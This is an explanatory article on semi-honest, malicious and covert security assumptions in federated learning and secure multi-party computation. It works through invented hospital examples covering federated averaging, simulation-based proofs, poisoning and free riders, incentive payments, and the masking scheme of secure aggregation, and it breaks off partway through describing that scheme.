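# Semi-honest and malicious security assumptions in federated learning

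## What do "semi-honest" and "malicious" mean when several parties train one model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several separate parties. Each party trains on its own records and shares only the result, usually with a central server. Researchers at Google introduced the method under this name in 2016 for use on phones, and hospitals and banks have since tried it on data they are not allowed to share.

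The terms "semi-honest" and "malicious" come from secure multi-party computation, the branch of cryptography by which parties compute a joint result while revealing only that result. Many privacy protocols for federated learning come from the same branch. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) considers it as a solution for hospitals that want to analyse their patient records jointly although law and privacy policy forbid them to pool the data. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn from everything it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. A proof that covers only semi-honest parties gives no assurance if a party deviates.

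### One round of training

In an invented example, five hospitals, A to E, want to train a model that reads chest scans, and one server coordinates the work. The hospitals are the participants, which hold data and train locally.

The standard training method, federated averaging, runs in rounds. In round $t$ the server sends the current model weights $w_t$ to the participants. Participant $k$, who holds $n_k$ records, starts from these weights and takes a number of small steps that reduce the model's error on its own records. Each step has the form $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average error on the participant's data and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The participant then sends the server its update $u_k$, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more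 records, and adds the result to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

For a single weight of the model, the invented hospitals might produce these numbers:

| Hospital | Records | Update to the weight | Share in the average, in hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | +0.2 | 8 |
| B | 3,000 | −0.1 | −3 |
| C | 1,500 | +0.4 | 6 |
| D | 1,000 | +0.3 | 3 |
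| E | 500 | −0.8 | −4 |

The last column adds up to 10, so the server raises this weight by 0.10. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and the server computes a sum like this for each one.

Five hospitals training one model is an example of cross-silo training, which is federated learning among a few organisations. The hospitals know each other by name, probably have a contract, and take part in every round. In cross-device training, the participants are a very large number of phones or other devices. The server picks a small fraction of them for each round, some drop out halfway, and nobody knows much about who holds them. Both settings use the same formula, but an assumption about good behaviour means something different in each. One bad participant among five hospitals, for example, is a fifth of the membership.

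The updates are sensitive because each hospital computes its update from patient records, and someone who sees a single update can sometimes reconstruct part of the data behind it. But the formula needs only the sum. Secure aggregation protocols give the server the sum of the updates but no single update, so the server should learn the 10 but never the 8 or the −4. A common construction hides each update behind random masks that cancel out in the sum. The goal comes first, though, including what "should learn" can mean when some of the parties are trying to learn more.

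### Following the protocol, and leaving it

Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, describes a semi-honest adversary as one that follows the specification exactly but studies the messages it received and its own internal state for information it was not meant to learn. Goldreich (2003), in *How to Play any Mental Game or a Completeness Theorem for Protocols*, summarises a founding result that he obtained with Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. In that summary, semi-honest parties keep track of all intermediate results and also share them. They may therefore collude by pooling what they know, as long as each sends the messages the protocol prescribes.

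The semi-honest assumption is strong enough to make some security problems trivial. As Lindell points out, a semi-honest party that wants to prove a statement can simply assert it, because a party that follows a protocol for proving true statements won't assert a false one. A group that needs a fair coin toss can let one member toss the coin and report the result. Similarly, if hospital E had to show that its update was within an agreed size limit, the other parties could accept E's statement that it was.

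Real protocols do more than that, but they can rely on the same trust less obviously. Suppose hospitals A and B need a random bit to decide whose scans will serve as the test set. *Malicious Security* (Heath, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, describes a protocol for this task. A and B each pick a random bit, A sends its bit $x$ to B, B sends its bit $y$ to A, and both take as the result $x \oplus y$, which is 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. The toss is fair if both follow the rules. But B sees $x$ before sending its own bit, so it can make the result 0 every time by sending $x$ back. A has no reason to suspect this after one toss, because an honest B would have sent the same bit half the time.

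If A scrambles its bit with a second random bit $r$, waits for $y$, and only then reveals $r$, B can no longer cheat but A can, because A sees $y$ first and can pick whichever $r$ produces the result it wants. The toss is safe only if A uses a commitment, which the semi-honest version did not need. A commitment works like a locked box that A gives to B. A can't change the contents after handing over the box, and B can't look inside until A hands over the key.

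Privacy can fail in the same way. Lindell analyses a protocol in which one party holds two secret bits and a second party may read one of them without revealing which. The reader sends two values. It computes one from a number it knows, using a function that only the holder can reverse, and picks the other at random, so that it does not know the number behind it. The holder recovers both numbers and uses each to mask one of the bits, so the reader can unmask only the bit whose number it knows. The proof of security against semi-honest parties is correct. But a reader who computes both values from known numbers can read both bits, and the holder cannot detect this because the two kinds of value look alike. Lindell calls the semi-honest adversary "very weak" for this reason, and adds that for some natural protocols even a badly chosen random number is enough of a deviation to break security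 completely.

A malicious adversary does not have to follow the protocol. According to Heath, a proof of semi-honest security has to deal with one known program, the protocol itself, while a proof of malicious security has to deal with every program the adversary could feasibly run in its place. A covert adversary falls between the two because it is willing to cheat, but not if the chance of being caught is high enough.

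The semi-honest model is still useful. Lindell considers it adequate when the parties essentially trust each other and want to ensure that no record of their input ends up elsewhere. That would fit five hospitals worried about a break-in at one of them after training ends, when an intruder could copy stored messages but could no longer alter the training. The model is also a step towards building stronger protocols. Goldreich, describing his own draft on the subject, says he treats semi-honest behaviour first and then "forces" malicious parties into it.

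### Security as a comparison with a trusted party

The standard definition of security compares the real world with an ideal one. In the ideal world, each of five hospitals privately sends a number to a trusted party that nobody can corrupt, which adds the numbers and returns the total. In the real world there is no trusted party, and the hospitals exchange messages according to a protocol. The protocol is secure if an adversary can achieve nothing in the real world that it could not also have achieved in the ideal one. Lindell and Pinkas reject defining security as a list of requirements, such as that nobody learns another hospital's number or falsifies the total, because the list may leave something out.

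A small protocol shows how to check this. The hospitals add their numbers in a ring, without the server, and keep only the last two digits, so that −3 counts as 97. Hospital A picks a random number between 0 and 99, say 57, adds its own 8 and sends 65 to B. B adds −3 and sends 62 to C. C adds 6 and sends 68 to D, D adds 3 and sends 71 to E, and E adds −4 and sends 67 back to A. A subtracts the 57 and announces the total, 10.

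B's view is everything it had in front of it, which consists of its own input, any random choices it made, and the messages it received (the 65 and the announced total). A simulator is a program in the ideal world that has only what B would have there, namely B's input of −3 and the total of 10. It must produce a view that nobody can distinguish from the real one. To do this, the simulator replaces the 65 with a random number between 0 and 99. Since A's 57 was random, the 65 was equally random from B's side, so the simulated view has exactly the same distribution as the real one. The simulator never had access to A's 8, so B cannot have learned anything about the 8 from its real view beyond what it could work out from −3 and 10.

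In general, let $I$ be the set of corrupted parties, $x_I$ their inputs, and $f(x)$ the result of the computation on everybody's inputs. A protocol for a function without randomness, such as a sum, is secure against semi-honest parties if it delivers the correct result and if there is an efficient simulator $S$ with

$$S\big(x_I, f(x)\big) \;\approx\; \text{view}_I(x)$$

The sign $\approx$ means that the two sides are computationally indistinguishable. For every efficient program $D$, the probability that $D$ outputs "real" differs between the two sides by at most a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$ as the security parameter $n$ (roughly, the length of the cryptographic keys) grows. Lindell states the definition for two parties, and extending it to a set of parties changes little.

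The ring passes this test for any one semi-honest hospital but fails for two. B knows that it sent 62 to C, and D knows that it received 68 from C, so together they can work out that C's number is 6. In the ideal world they would learn only that A, C and E together contributed 10. No simulator can produce a view containing C's exact number from that information. Lindell and Pinkas count the belief that semi-honest behaviour rules out collusion among the common errors of the data-mining literature, and they illustrate it with a protocol that begins in the same way. The ring's corruption threshold, the largest number of corrupted parties for which its guarantee holds, is one.

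The ring fails if even one hospital is malicious. A learns the total before the others and announces it, so A can announce 40 regardless of what the others contributed. A simulator in the ideal world could not reproduce this, because it must submit A's input before seeing the total, which would then be 40 only by chance.

Comparing views no longer suffices here. Lindell gives two reasons: a malicious party may ignore the input it was supposed to use, so that there is no agreed input from which to forge a view, and it may damage what the honest parties receive, which its own view need not reveal. The malicious definition therefore compares outcomes for everybody. For every efficient adversary program $P$ that attacks the real protocol $\pi$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ that attacks the ideal computation of $f$, such that

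$$\text{Ideal}_{f,S}(x) \;\approx\; \text{Real}_{\pi,P}(x)$$

where each side contains the adversary's output together with the outputs of all honest parties. The order matters: the simulator may depend on the attack. In a typical proof it runs the attacker's program as a subroutine, feeds it forged messages, works out from the replies which input the attacker is in effect using, sends that input to the trusted party, and fits the rest of the forgery to the total that comes back.

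This comparison guarantees privacy, because the adversary's output is the same in both worlds, and correctness, because the honest parties' outputs are also the same. It also ensures that the corrupted parties choose their inputs independently of the honest parties' inputs. Lindell illustrates this last property with a sealed-bid auction in which a cheat bids exactly one dollar more than an honest rival. The cheat can do this without learning the rival's bid, so a definition that covered only privacy would not rule out the attack.

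The total itself reveals information, even if a perfect trusted party computes it. If A, B, C and D pool their numbers, which sum to 14, they can subtract that from the total of 10 to get E's −4. Lindell and Pinkas explain that cryptography can ensure that the parties learn only the result, but whether the result is safe to reveal is a separate decision. This is a serious limit with five participants, but a single contribution is much harder to isolate when thousands of phones take part in a round.

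### When a party stops the protocol

The ideal world described so far gives stronger guarantees than many real protocols can provide. Heath points out that no cryptography can prevent an adversary from switching off its machine. Messages travel one at a time, so one party learns the result first, and if that party is malicious, it can leave before the others learn anything.

Cryptographers handle this by weakening the ideal world. In the version called security with abort, the trusted party collects the inputs, computes the result and gives it to the corrupted parties first. The adversary then chooses whether to continue, in which case the honest parties receive their result, or to abort, in which case they learn only that the computation failed. Cheating can therefore stop the protocol, but it cannot make honest parties accept a wrong result or leak their inputs. A protocol that broke down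 only when hospital C's number was positive would not meet this definition, because the breakdown would reveal something about C.

Guaranteed output is the stronger promise: honest parties get a correct result even if corrupted parties try to disrupt the protocol. It includes fairness, which means that corrupted parties receive a result only if the honest ones do. How many malicious parties a protocol can tolerate depends on which promise it makes. For $m$ parties of whom $t$ are corrupted, Lindell and Pinkas report these general results:

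| Corrupted parties | What is possible for any function | Five hospitals without a server |
|---|---|---|
| $t < m/3$ | Guaranteed output, over ordinary links between pairs of parties | 1 corrupted |
| $t < m/2$ | Guaranteed output, if there is also a broadcast channel that delivers the same message to everyone | up to 2 corrupted |
| $t \geq m/2$ | Security with abort only | up to 4 corrupted |

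These results establish which protocols can exist in theory, but such a protocol may be far too slow for a model with a billion weights. Goldreich (1999), in *Preface to Special Issue on General Secure Multi-Party Computation*, describes the early results as the same trade-off between requiring an honest majority and letting dishonest players suspend the execution, in which case the others detect them as bad. Detection may deter a hospital with a reputation to lose, but it hardly deters someone using an anonymous phone.

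In federated learning, every message usually passes through the server. If the server stops responding, the round ends, however many hospitals are honest. A protocol therefore cannot guarantee output against a malicious server unless the participants have another way to communicate.

### What a threat model has to settle

The phrase "secure against malicious adversaries" is therefore incomplete. A threat model describes the attacks that a protocol is meant to withstand. Defining it requires answering at least five questions, and the answer to one does not determine the others.

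| Question | Possible answers | One choice for the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be corrupted? | The server, participants, or both | Both |
| How do they behave? | Semi-honest, covert or malicious | Server semi-honest, hospitals malicious |
| How many are there? | Any number up to the corruption threshold | The server and at most two hospitals |
| Do they collude? | They act separately, or pool knowledge and coordinate | The server may collude with both |
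| What does the protocol promise? | Privacy, correctness, availability | Privacy and correctness |

Availability here means that honest parties get their result, as guaranteed output requires. The last row needs the closest reading because a federated learning protocol can easily provide privacy without correctness. A protocol may hide every update from a malicious server and still let that server publish any model it likes as the average. The hospitals cannot redo the sum to check it because they never see the individual updates.

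Security can depend on which parties collude as well as how many are corrupted. A protocol that tolerates a curious server, and separately tolerates two curious hospitals, may still fail when the server and one hospital share what they have seen, as the ring failed when B and D did. Most definitions, including those above, also assume static corruption, meaning that the set of corrupted parties is fixed before the protocol starts. Lindell and Pinkas also describe adaptive corruption, in which the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt while the protocol runs. This better describes an intruder who breaks into hospital D's network partway through a training run that lasts for weeks.

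### Freely chosen inputs, and an anomaly

Even the malicious definition lets a party choose a false input. In the ideal world a corrupted hospital sends the trusted party a number, which need not come from its patient records. Hospital E can send −4,000 where honest training would have given −4. The trusted party will correctly add the numbers it receives, but the model will be ruined. Lindell and Pinkas list this among the acts that the definition cannot prevent, along with refusing to take part and stopping early, and they call the free choice of input "arguably, a legitimate strategy". It is legitimate in an auction, where bidders may bid what they please. In federated learning it allows poisoning, the submission of false data or updates to damage or steer the shared model, and a proof of malicious security for the aggregation step does not rule this out. A group can restrict false inputs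 by changing the function, for instance by having the trusted party reject numbers above an agreed size, but E could still send a false number within the limit.

Because of the same freedom, a protocol that withstands malicious parties does not always withstand semi-honest ones, even though semi-honest parties do less. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) points this out.

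A two-hospital example shows how a protocol can be secure under the malicious definition but insecure under the semi-honest one. Hospitals A and B each hold one bit, which is 1 if they have treated a patient with a certain rare disease and 0 if not. Only B should learn whether at least one of them has. In the protocol, A sends its bit to B, and B works out the answer. This is secure under the malicious definition because, although a corrupted B learns A's bit, it could also learn that bit in the ideal world by sending the trusted party a 0 instead of its true input, which makes the answer equal A's bit. Under the semi-honest definition, B must use its true input. If that input is 1, the answer is 1 whatever A holds, so B learns nothing about A's bit in the ideal world. In the real protocol B sees A's bit, and no simulator can generate that message from B's input and the answer, so the protocol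 is insecure.

Hazay and Lindell repair the mismatch by slightly changing the semi-honest definition to let the adversary change the input it received. The mismatch does little harm in secure aggregation, because a hospital that changes its number in a sum can predict exactly how the total will move and so gains no information. It can do more harm when a function has a threshold or a yes-or-no answer. A consortium that computes such a function, say to find out whether any member has seen a certain condition, should check for proofs of both semi-honest and malicious security.

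## Why can organisations training together not assume that the others are honest?

Even five hospitals that know each other by name and have signed a contract cannot safely assume that every member will be semi-honest. A member sometimes benefits from breaking the rules and sometimes breaks them without knowing it, and the others may be unable to tell in either case.

### Competitors with a shared model

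Organisations that train a model together are often rivals. A bank gains from a better fraud model, and gains again if the other banks' models are worse than its own. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, turn this conflict into a game. In the simplest version, $N$ players want to estimate a single average, for example the mean of some blood value across a region. Each player should send the server the mean of its own records, and the server averages these and returns the result. Player $i$ then receives the reward

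$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert \theta_j - \mu \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_i \lVert \theta_i - \mu \rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is the true average and $\theta_j$ is the estimate that player $j$ ends up with. The first term is the rivals' average squared error, which counts in $i$'s favour. The second is $i$'s own squared error, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight that $i$ gives to its own accuracy compared with its rivals' mistakes.

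Suppose that hospitals A to E compete for the same patients, and that each would have an expected squared error of 100 if it used only its own records. If all five are honest, the average of what they send has an error of 100/5 = 20. If E adds a random number with mean zero and variance 100 to what it sends, the server divides the sum by five, so the error of A, B, C and D rises by 100/25 = 4, to 24. E knows which number it added, so it can subtract a fifth of it from the result and keep its error of 20. E therefore gains an advantage of 4 over its competitors, however much it cares about its own accuracy.

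A can protect itself by mixing the server's average with its own. The best mixture gives A's own mean a weight of about 5% if E's noise has a variance of 100, and 83% if the variance is 10,000. The weight stays below 100% for any finite amount of noise, and E gains by adding more noise as long as A gives the server's average any weight. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game therefore has no Nash equilibrium with finite manipulation. In the limit of unbounded noise, the organisations learn nothing from each other.

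Unlimited noise is unlikely in practice, since a server would notice a blood value of a million. In an appendix, Dorner and colleagues cap the noise, exclude lies that push the average in a fixed direction, and get a much milder result. Every player still adds as much noise as the cap allows, but with the variance capped at 100, each of the five hospitals ends up with an error of 33, which is worse than 20 but far better than 100. The uncapped result is therefore better evidence of the direction of the incentive than of what would happen to a real consortium.

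The incentive also depends entirely on the first term of the reward. Two lenders in the same city probably have this incentive, but a public hospital that wants patients elsewhere to receive good treatment does not. The behaviour carries over from averages to models. *FedThief* (2025) describes participants who upload harmful updates and recompute the correct ones locally, which degrades the shared model but not their private one.

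### A price on deviation

Dorner and colleagues propose to restore honesty with money. If $m_i$ is what player $i$ sent and $\bar m$ is the average of everything the server received, player $i$ pays

$$p_i = C\,\lVert m_i - \bar m \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert m_j - \bar m \rVert^2$$

The first part charges $i$ for its distance from the average, and the second gives it a share of what the others pay. The server keeps nothing, and if everybody is honest, the expected payment is zero.

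In the hospital example, E's noise adds $64C$ to its own charge. It also drags the average away from the other four, which brings E an extra $4C$ from their charges. The noise therefore costs E $60C$ and earns it 4, so it stops paying when $C$ is above 1/15. The general condition is

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}$$

Above this threshold, honesty by all players is a Nash equilibrium. A player is also better off joining than training only on its own data if the others take part honestly and $\lambda_i$ exceeds $N/(N-1)^2$, which is 5/16 for five players.

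The proof assumes that players value money and accuracy on one common scale, and that the server computes the payments honestly. The proof does not rule out collusion. Dorner and colleagues expect the scheme to withstand small coalitions, but a large one could shift the average towards its own false reports and so lower its members' charges. The server must also see every $m_i$, which secure aggregation prevents, so a consortium that hides the updates from the server would need further cryptography to compute the penalty.

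Honest members can also end up paying. In the training round described earlier, the five hospitals sent updates of +0.2, −0.1, +0.4, +0.3 and −0.8 for one weight of the model. The simple average is 0, so E owes $0.64C$ and gets $0.075C$ back, while each of the other four receives more than it pays. E was honest, but it has only 500 records, which makes its update noisy, and its patients may differ from everyone else's. The theory assumes that all players draw their data from a common distribution, so none can predict that it will be the outlier, and such payments average out. A hospital that knows it is unusual can predict this and may stay away, even though the model needs data like its own to work for all patients. Dorner and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise using the scheme only among firms, with $C$ as low as possible.

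For groups that cannot exchange money, they suggest that the server return a noisier average to players whose reports look suspicious. The original theorem about this variant contained an error, which they found while using a language model to translate the paper into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A player that ignores the server's answer loses nothing when the answer gets noisier, so it can add unlimited noise to its own report. The corrected theorem limits how far players may ignore the server. This in effect assumes that every member wants at least some benefit from the collaboration, so the theorem does not cover pure saboteurs.

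The experiments tested the payments on FeMNIST, a dataset of characters handwritten by 3,597 people, and on a dataset of tweets labelled by sentiment. Each writer represented one participant. At each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen writers sent updates, and a third of all writers added noise to theirs. Dorner and colleagues then calculated which noise level would have benefited a participant most, counting damage to the shared model as a gain. Participants benefited from adding noise when there was no penalty, but a large enough penalty made it best to add almost none on both datasets.

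The amount that honest players paid differed between the two datasets. On FeMNIST, heavy noise raised the model's loss, the measure of error used in training, by 0.042, and a $C$ of 0.00005 was enough to make that unprofitable. Even at four times this $C$, nine in ten honest writers paid less than 0.006. On the tweets, a lower noise level raised the loss by 0.079, and deterrence needed a larger $C$. At the largest value tried, one in ten honest writers paid more than 0.034, a sizeable fraction of the harm the payments were meant to prevent. The simulated players could cheat only by adding random noise. The theory for training in many rounds has the same limit, and also assumes that players fix their noise levels in advance instead of reacting to how training goes.

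### Members who contribute nothing

A member can also gain from cheating without wishing anyone harm. Training takes computing time and staff, and a member that skips it still receives the model. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) uses the term free riders for participants who want the trained model without contributing data, and lists several ways to fake an update. The crudest is to send back the model just received, perhaps with a little noise added. A better way is to subtract the previous model from the current one and send the difference. If the server raised a weight by 0.10 in the last round, a free-riding hospital E sends something close to +0.10 in the next. This is very plausible because it is close to the members' average update from the last round. Training usually still converges with free riders, but the honest members do all the work and the model is worse than it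 could have been.

Hospital E can do this without being interested in other hospitals' patients, but it is still outside the semi-honest model, which requires it to run the program.

In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) argues that free-riding is a particular risk between organisations, because their costs and benefits differ and the collaboration can last for years. A member may start honestly and stop when its budget shrinks or its priorities change, which makes it harder to catch than one that never trained. Nakamura tested an existing detection method in simulations where 30% of the participants behaved honestly for two rounds and then began to free-ride. The method records which weights each participant's training changes most and adds up these records over all rounds, so the honest rounds hid the later free-riding.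 On a standard set of handwritten digits, the method scored about 0.2 out of 1 against free riders who sent the difference between two models. A high score requires finding most free riders while accusing few honest members.

Nakamura's method judges each round separately, comparing each submission with forgeries that the server makes from old models. It reached an average score of at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 main settings. Like the penalty of Dorner and colleagues, it needs an honest server that sees each individual update. It also requires that fewer than half of the members are free riders. Consortia can therefore detect free-riding to a useful degree, but mostly if they do not hide their updates from the server.

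### Honest organisations with compromised computers

A hospital that intends to follow the protocol can also lose control of its computers. If an intruder or a disloyal employee changes the training program at hospital D, D becomes a malicious party while its management still believes it is following the protocol. Troopers' *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), a conference talk on attacks against training systems in general, says that unauthorised access to any component of such a system could affect the confidentiality and integrity of the models. It does not say how often this happens to members of a consortium.

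The risk that at least one member is compromised grows with the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 3% chance per year of losing control of its training system, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one member in a year is 14% with five members and 78% with fifty. A consortium that assumes every member is semi-honest therefore depends on the member with the weakest security. If all members install the same training software, the events are not independent, because one tampered release could corrupt every member at once, which is more than any corruption threshold allows for.

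Faulty software can make an organisation send false updates in good faith. For example, an upgrade at hospital C might make its program read scans at the wrong scale. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on training between organisations. One platform developer described tools for catching errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Others said that faults are hard to trace because developers usually have only restricted access to another organisation's system. They also said that some clients lacked confidence in outside results even when no error had appeared. Unlike a semi-honest proof, a proof of malicious security covers such accidents as far as the protocol itself is concerned.

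### What the other members can see

Members cannot check each other's updates, because there is no known correct value to compare an honest update with. When E sends −0.8 and the others send numbers between −0.1 and +0.4, E may have unusual patients, too few records, a software fault or a reason to damage the model. The others would need E's records to find out which, but federated learning keeps those records at E.

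Even the simplest figures are hard to verify. Each hospital reports its own number of records to the server, and this number sets its share of the average. If E reports 10,000 records instead of its true 500, its share rises from 5% to 51%, and the example weight falls by 0.34 instead of rising by 0.10. Nakamura therefore uses a simple average, which removes the incentive to inflate the count but gives a hospital with 500 records as much influence as one with 4,000.

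Secure aggregation makes checking harder still, because it hides each hospital's update to protect patients and so hides false updates too. The hospitals can test the shared model on their own scans. If its accuracy drops, they know that something has gone wrong, but not who caused it or whether anybody cheated.

### The case for contracts and reputation

The best counterargument is that organisations, unlike anonymous phones, are identifiable, have lawyers and have something to lose. Consortia rely on this in practice. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed between May and September 2025 said their projects ran within established relationships under legal contracts. The contracts set out the training protocol, what data each member should provide, who may use the model and what happens after a violation. In every deployment, one trusted organisation coordinated the work, including the aggregation.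 One interviewee from a healthcare platform said the nature of its collaborations did not require privacy-enhancing technologies.

The way these groups form also weakens the motives described above. Members tend to be of similar size, contribute roughly equal amounts and receive the same model. Interviewees suggested that the conflict of interest is smaller still where organisations hold different kinds of data, where the aim is a social good, or where two small competitors work together to compete with a large one. A game in which every member wants the others to fail is a poor model of such groups.

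The interviews are good evidence of how people run these projects, but weaker evidence that their trust is justified. Only four of the 21 interviewees worked for organisations that contribute data, while ten worked for platforms and seven were researchers. About half of the projects were still proofs of concept. The interviews also provide little evidence about consortia that never formed because the prospective members did not trust each other. Kuo and colleagues say that contracts add no technical defence against an attack but provide "a legal means of retaliation" and enough trust to go ahead.

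Some protocols rely on the same reasoning. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) divides the server's work among three machines run by different organisations and assumes that these servers and all participants are semi-honest. It justifies the assumption about the servers by saying that the reputational damage and legal consequences of deviating outweigh the potential gain. In support, it cites *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025), which challenges that belief.

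### When the threat of punishment works

Aumann and Lindell (2010) developed the covert model in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* with a view to companies and institutions that cannot risk the embarrassment of getting caught cheating. They give the protocol a deterrence factor $\varepsilon$, which is above 0 and at most 1. If a party uses a strategy that lets it cheat successfully with probability $p$, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least $\varepsilon p$. The bound has to depend on $p$ because nobody can catch a party more often than it cheats.

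To define this formally, Aumann and Lindell change the ideal world. A corrupted party may now instruct the trusted party to let it cheat, and the trusted party sends it the honest parties' inputs. With probability $\varepsilon$, the trusted party then tells the honest parties who cheated. In a stronger version, the cheat receives the inputs only if it is not caught. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker version, in which a caught cheat still has the inputs, to a law that lets bank robbers keep the money after their arrest.

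One of their protocols shows how a deterrence factor can arise. Two parties want to compute a function of their private inputs, and one of them prepares an encrypted version of the computation. The other can't see whether it computes the right function, so the first party prepares three versions, and the second picks two at random to have opened and uses the third. If one version is doctored, it has a 2/3 chance of being opened. A separate check on how the parties feed in their inputs catches cheating with a probability of at least 3/4, and the two checks together give a deterrence factor of 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Using ten versions and a correspondingly stricter input check raises it to about 9/10.

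Whether a factor of 1/2 is enough depends on the stakes. Let $G$ be the gain from cheating, $P$ the penalty, including lost business and reputation, and $q$ the probability that the penalty actually falls on the cheat. A cheat that keeps its gain can expect $G - qP$, so cheating does not pay if

$$q > \frac{G}{P}$$

If a cheat that gets caught gains nothing, the threshold drops to $G/(G+P)$. Suppose hospital E could gain €200,000 by cheating and would lose €1,000,000 as punishment. To deter it, $q$ must be above 20% if it keeps the gain when caught, and above about 17% if it doesn't.

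For a contract, $q$ is the product of two probabilities, since the other hospitals have to notice the cheating and then also show that E did it. With the same gain and penalty, and assuming that E keeps its gain, the expected results are these:

| Chance that the others notice | Chance that they can then prove it was E | $q$ | Expected result for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | −€300,000 |
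| 30% | 80% | 24% | −€40,000 |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | +€100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | +€199,000 |

E profits from cheating in half of the rows above, even though it stands to lose five times what it can gain. The argument of Jin and colleagues, which compares $P$ with $G$, therefore wrongly implies that E should never cheat. A larger fine helps only up to a point, because with a $q$ of 0.1% it would have to exceed €200 million, which is more than many hospitals could pay.

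A very small $q$ is plausible. Jagielski and colleagues simulated parties that deviate while training a model under protocols with only semi-honest security, and found attacks that carry essentially no risk of detection. Concern for its reputation gives a party no reason to refrain from these attacks. Some of the other attacks, such as reconstructing training data, are not stealthy, and a contract may well deter those.

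Organisations may also be unable to prove that a participant cheated. Aumann and Lindell insist that the protocol itself must detect cheating and identify the cheat, because honest parties who receive odd-looking messages often can't conclude anything from a single run. Plain federated averaging has no step at which a hospital learns that "E has cheated". Even a covert protocol may produce evidence that convinces only the parties who took part. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) identifies this as a drawback that rules out covert protocols in many practical settings. The paper improves on an earlier design that gives the honest party a proof of cheating that any third party, such as a court or an arbitrator, can check.

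A proof of this kind must also protect the accused. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) requires that a dishonest accuser cannot frame an honest party, and that a party whose machine stops does not count as a cheat. Hospitals would want both guarantees before signing a contract with large fines. If outsiders can check the evidence, the parties no longer have to guess what a reputation is worth. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) shows how to set payments so that honesty becomes the rational choice. Detection does not have to add much running time either. For computations among three parties, *ECHO* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a covert protocol whose main phase takes 1.26 times as long as the semi-honest one for ordinary arithmetic.

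Covert security does not cover the behaviour described at the start of this section, though. Aumann and Lindell's definition, like the malicious one, lets every party choose its own input, so a hospital is not cheating if it adds noise to its update, copies the last round's change or makes up its number of records. Even a protocol with a deterrence factor of 1 would not detect this. The contract can still forbid all of these, but the hospitals then have to find the evidence outside the protocol, for instance through an auditor with access to E's records and training logs.

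A penalty also does not deter an intruder. If someone breaks into hospital D and alters its updates, D bears the fine and the bad press, while the intruder keeps the gain. The threat of a penalty gives D a reason to invest in security, which lowers the chance of a break-in, but it cannot make D's computers semi-honest after a break-in or a software fault.

The coordinator is harder to hold to a contract than any other member because the hospitals cannot redo its sum, whereas the server could inspect a hospital's false update if the consortium allowed it. One of Kuo's interviewees, who worked on a financial application, did not expect people to keep trusting a single party in the long run.

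## How does a protocol proven safe against semi-honest parties fail when the server lies?

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a secure aggregation protocol developed at Google for phones. Its two variants share most of their steps, but one is proven secure against semi-honest parties and the other is proven to preserve privacy against malicious ones. In the semi-honest variant, a server can read a hospital's update by lying about which participants are still present. To the hospitals, this looks the same as an ordinary lost connection.

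### Masks that cancel

Every pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. If hospitals A and B agree on 23, A adds 23 and B subtracts 23. All arithmetic is modulo some number $R$ (100 in the ring of hospitals described earlier), so a masked value looks uniformly random to anyone who does not know the masks.

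Each pair needs a separate random number for every weight of the model. To avoid sending them all, the pair agrees on a short seed, and each side expands it with a pseudorandom generator, which turns the seed into a long sequence that looks random. They obtain the seed by Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Each participant $u$ picks a private key $a_u$ and publishes $g^{a_u}$, where $g$ is a fixed element of a suitable group. A raises B's public key to the power $a_A$, B raises A's public key to the power $a_B$, and both get $g^{a_A a_B}$, which they hash to get the seed $s_{A,B}$. The server passes on the public keys but can't compute the seed from them. If it learned A's private key, though, it could compute every seed A shares.

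### Dropouts and the second mask

Phones often lose their connection. If A disappears after the others have masked their updates, the masks they share with A no longer cancel. The others could send the server the seeds they share with A, but another participant may disappear before doing so, which would require another round of recovery, and so on. In this protocol, each participant therefore splits its private key into shares in advance, using Shamir's secret sharing, so that any $t$ shares recover the key and $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it. It sends one encrypted share to each of the other participants through the server.

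With $t = 2$, the shares are points on a straight line, and the secret is the height of the line at zero. Suppose the secret is 20 and its owner picks a random slope of 7. Hospitals A to E then receive the shares 27, 34, 41, 48 and 55. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is compatible with every possible secret. Larger thresholds use curves of higher degree, and the real calculation is modulo a large prime.

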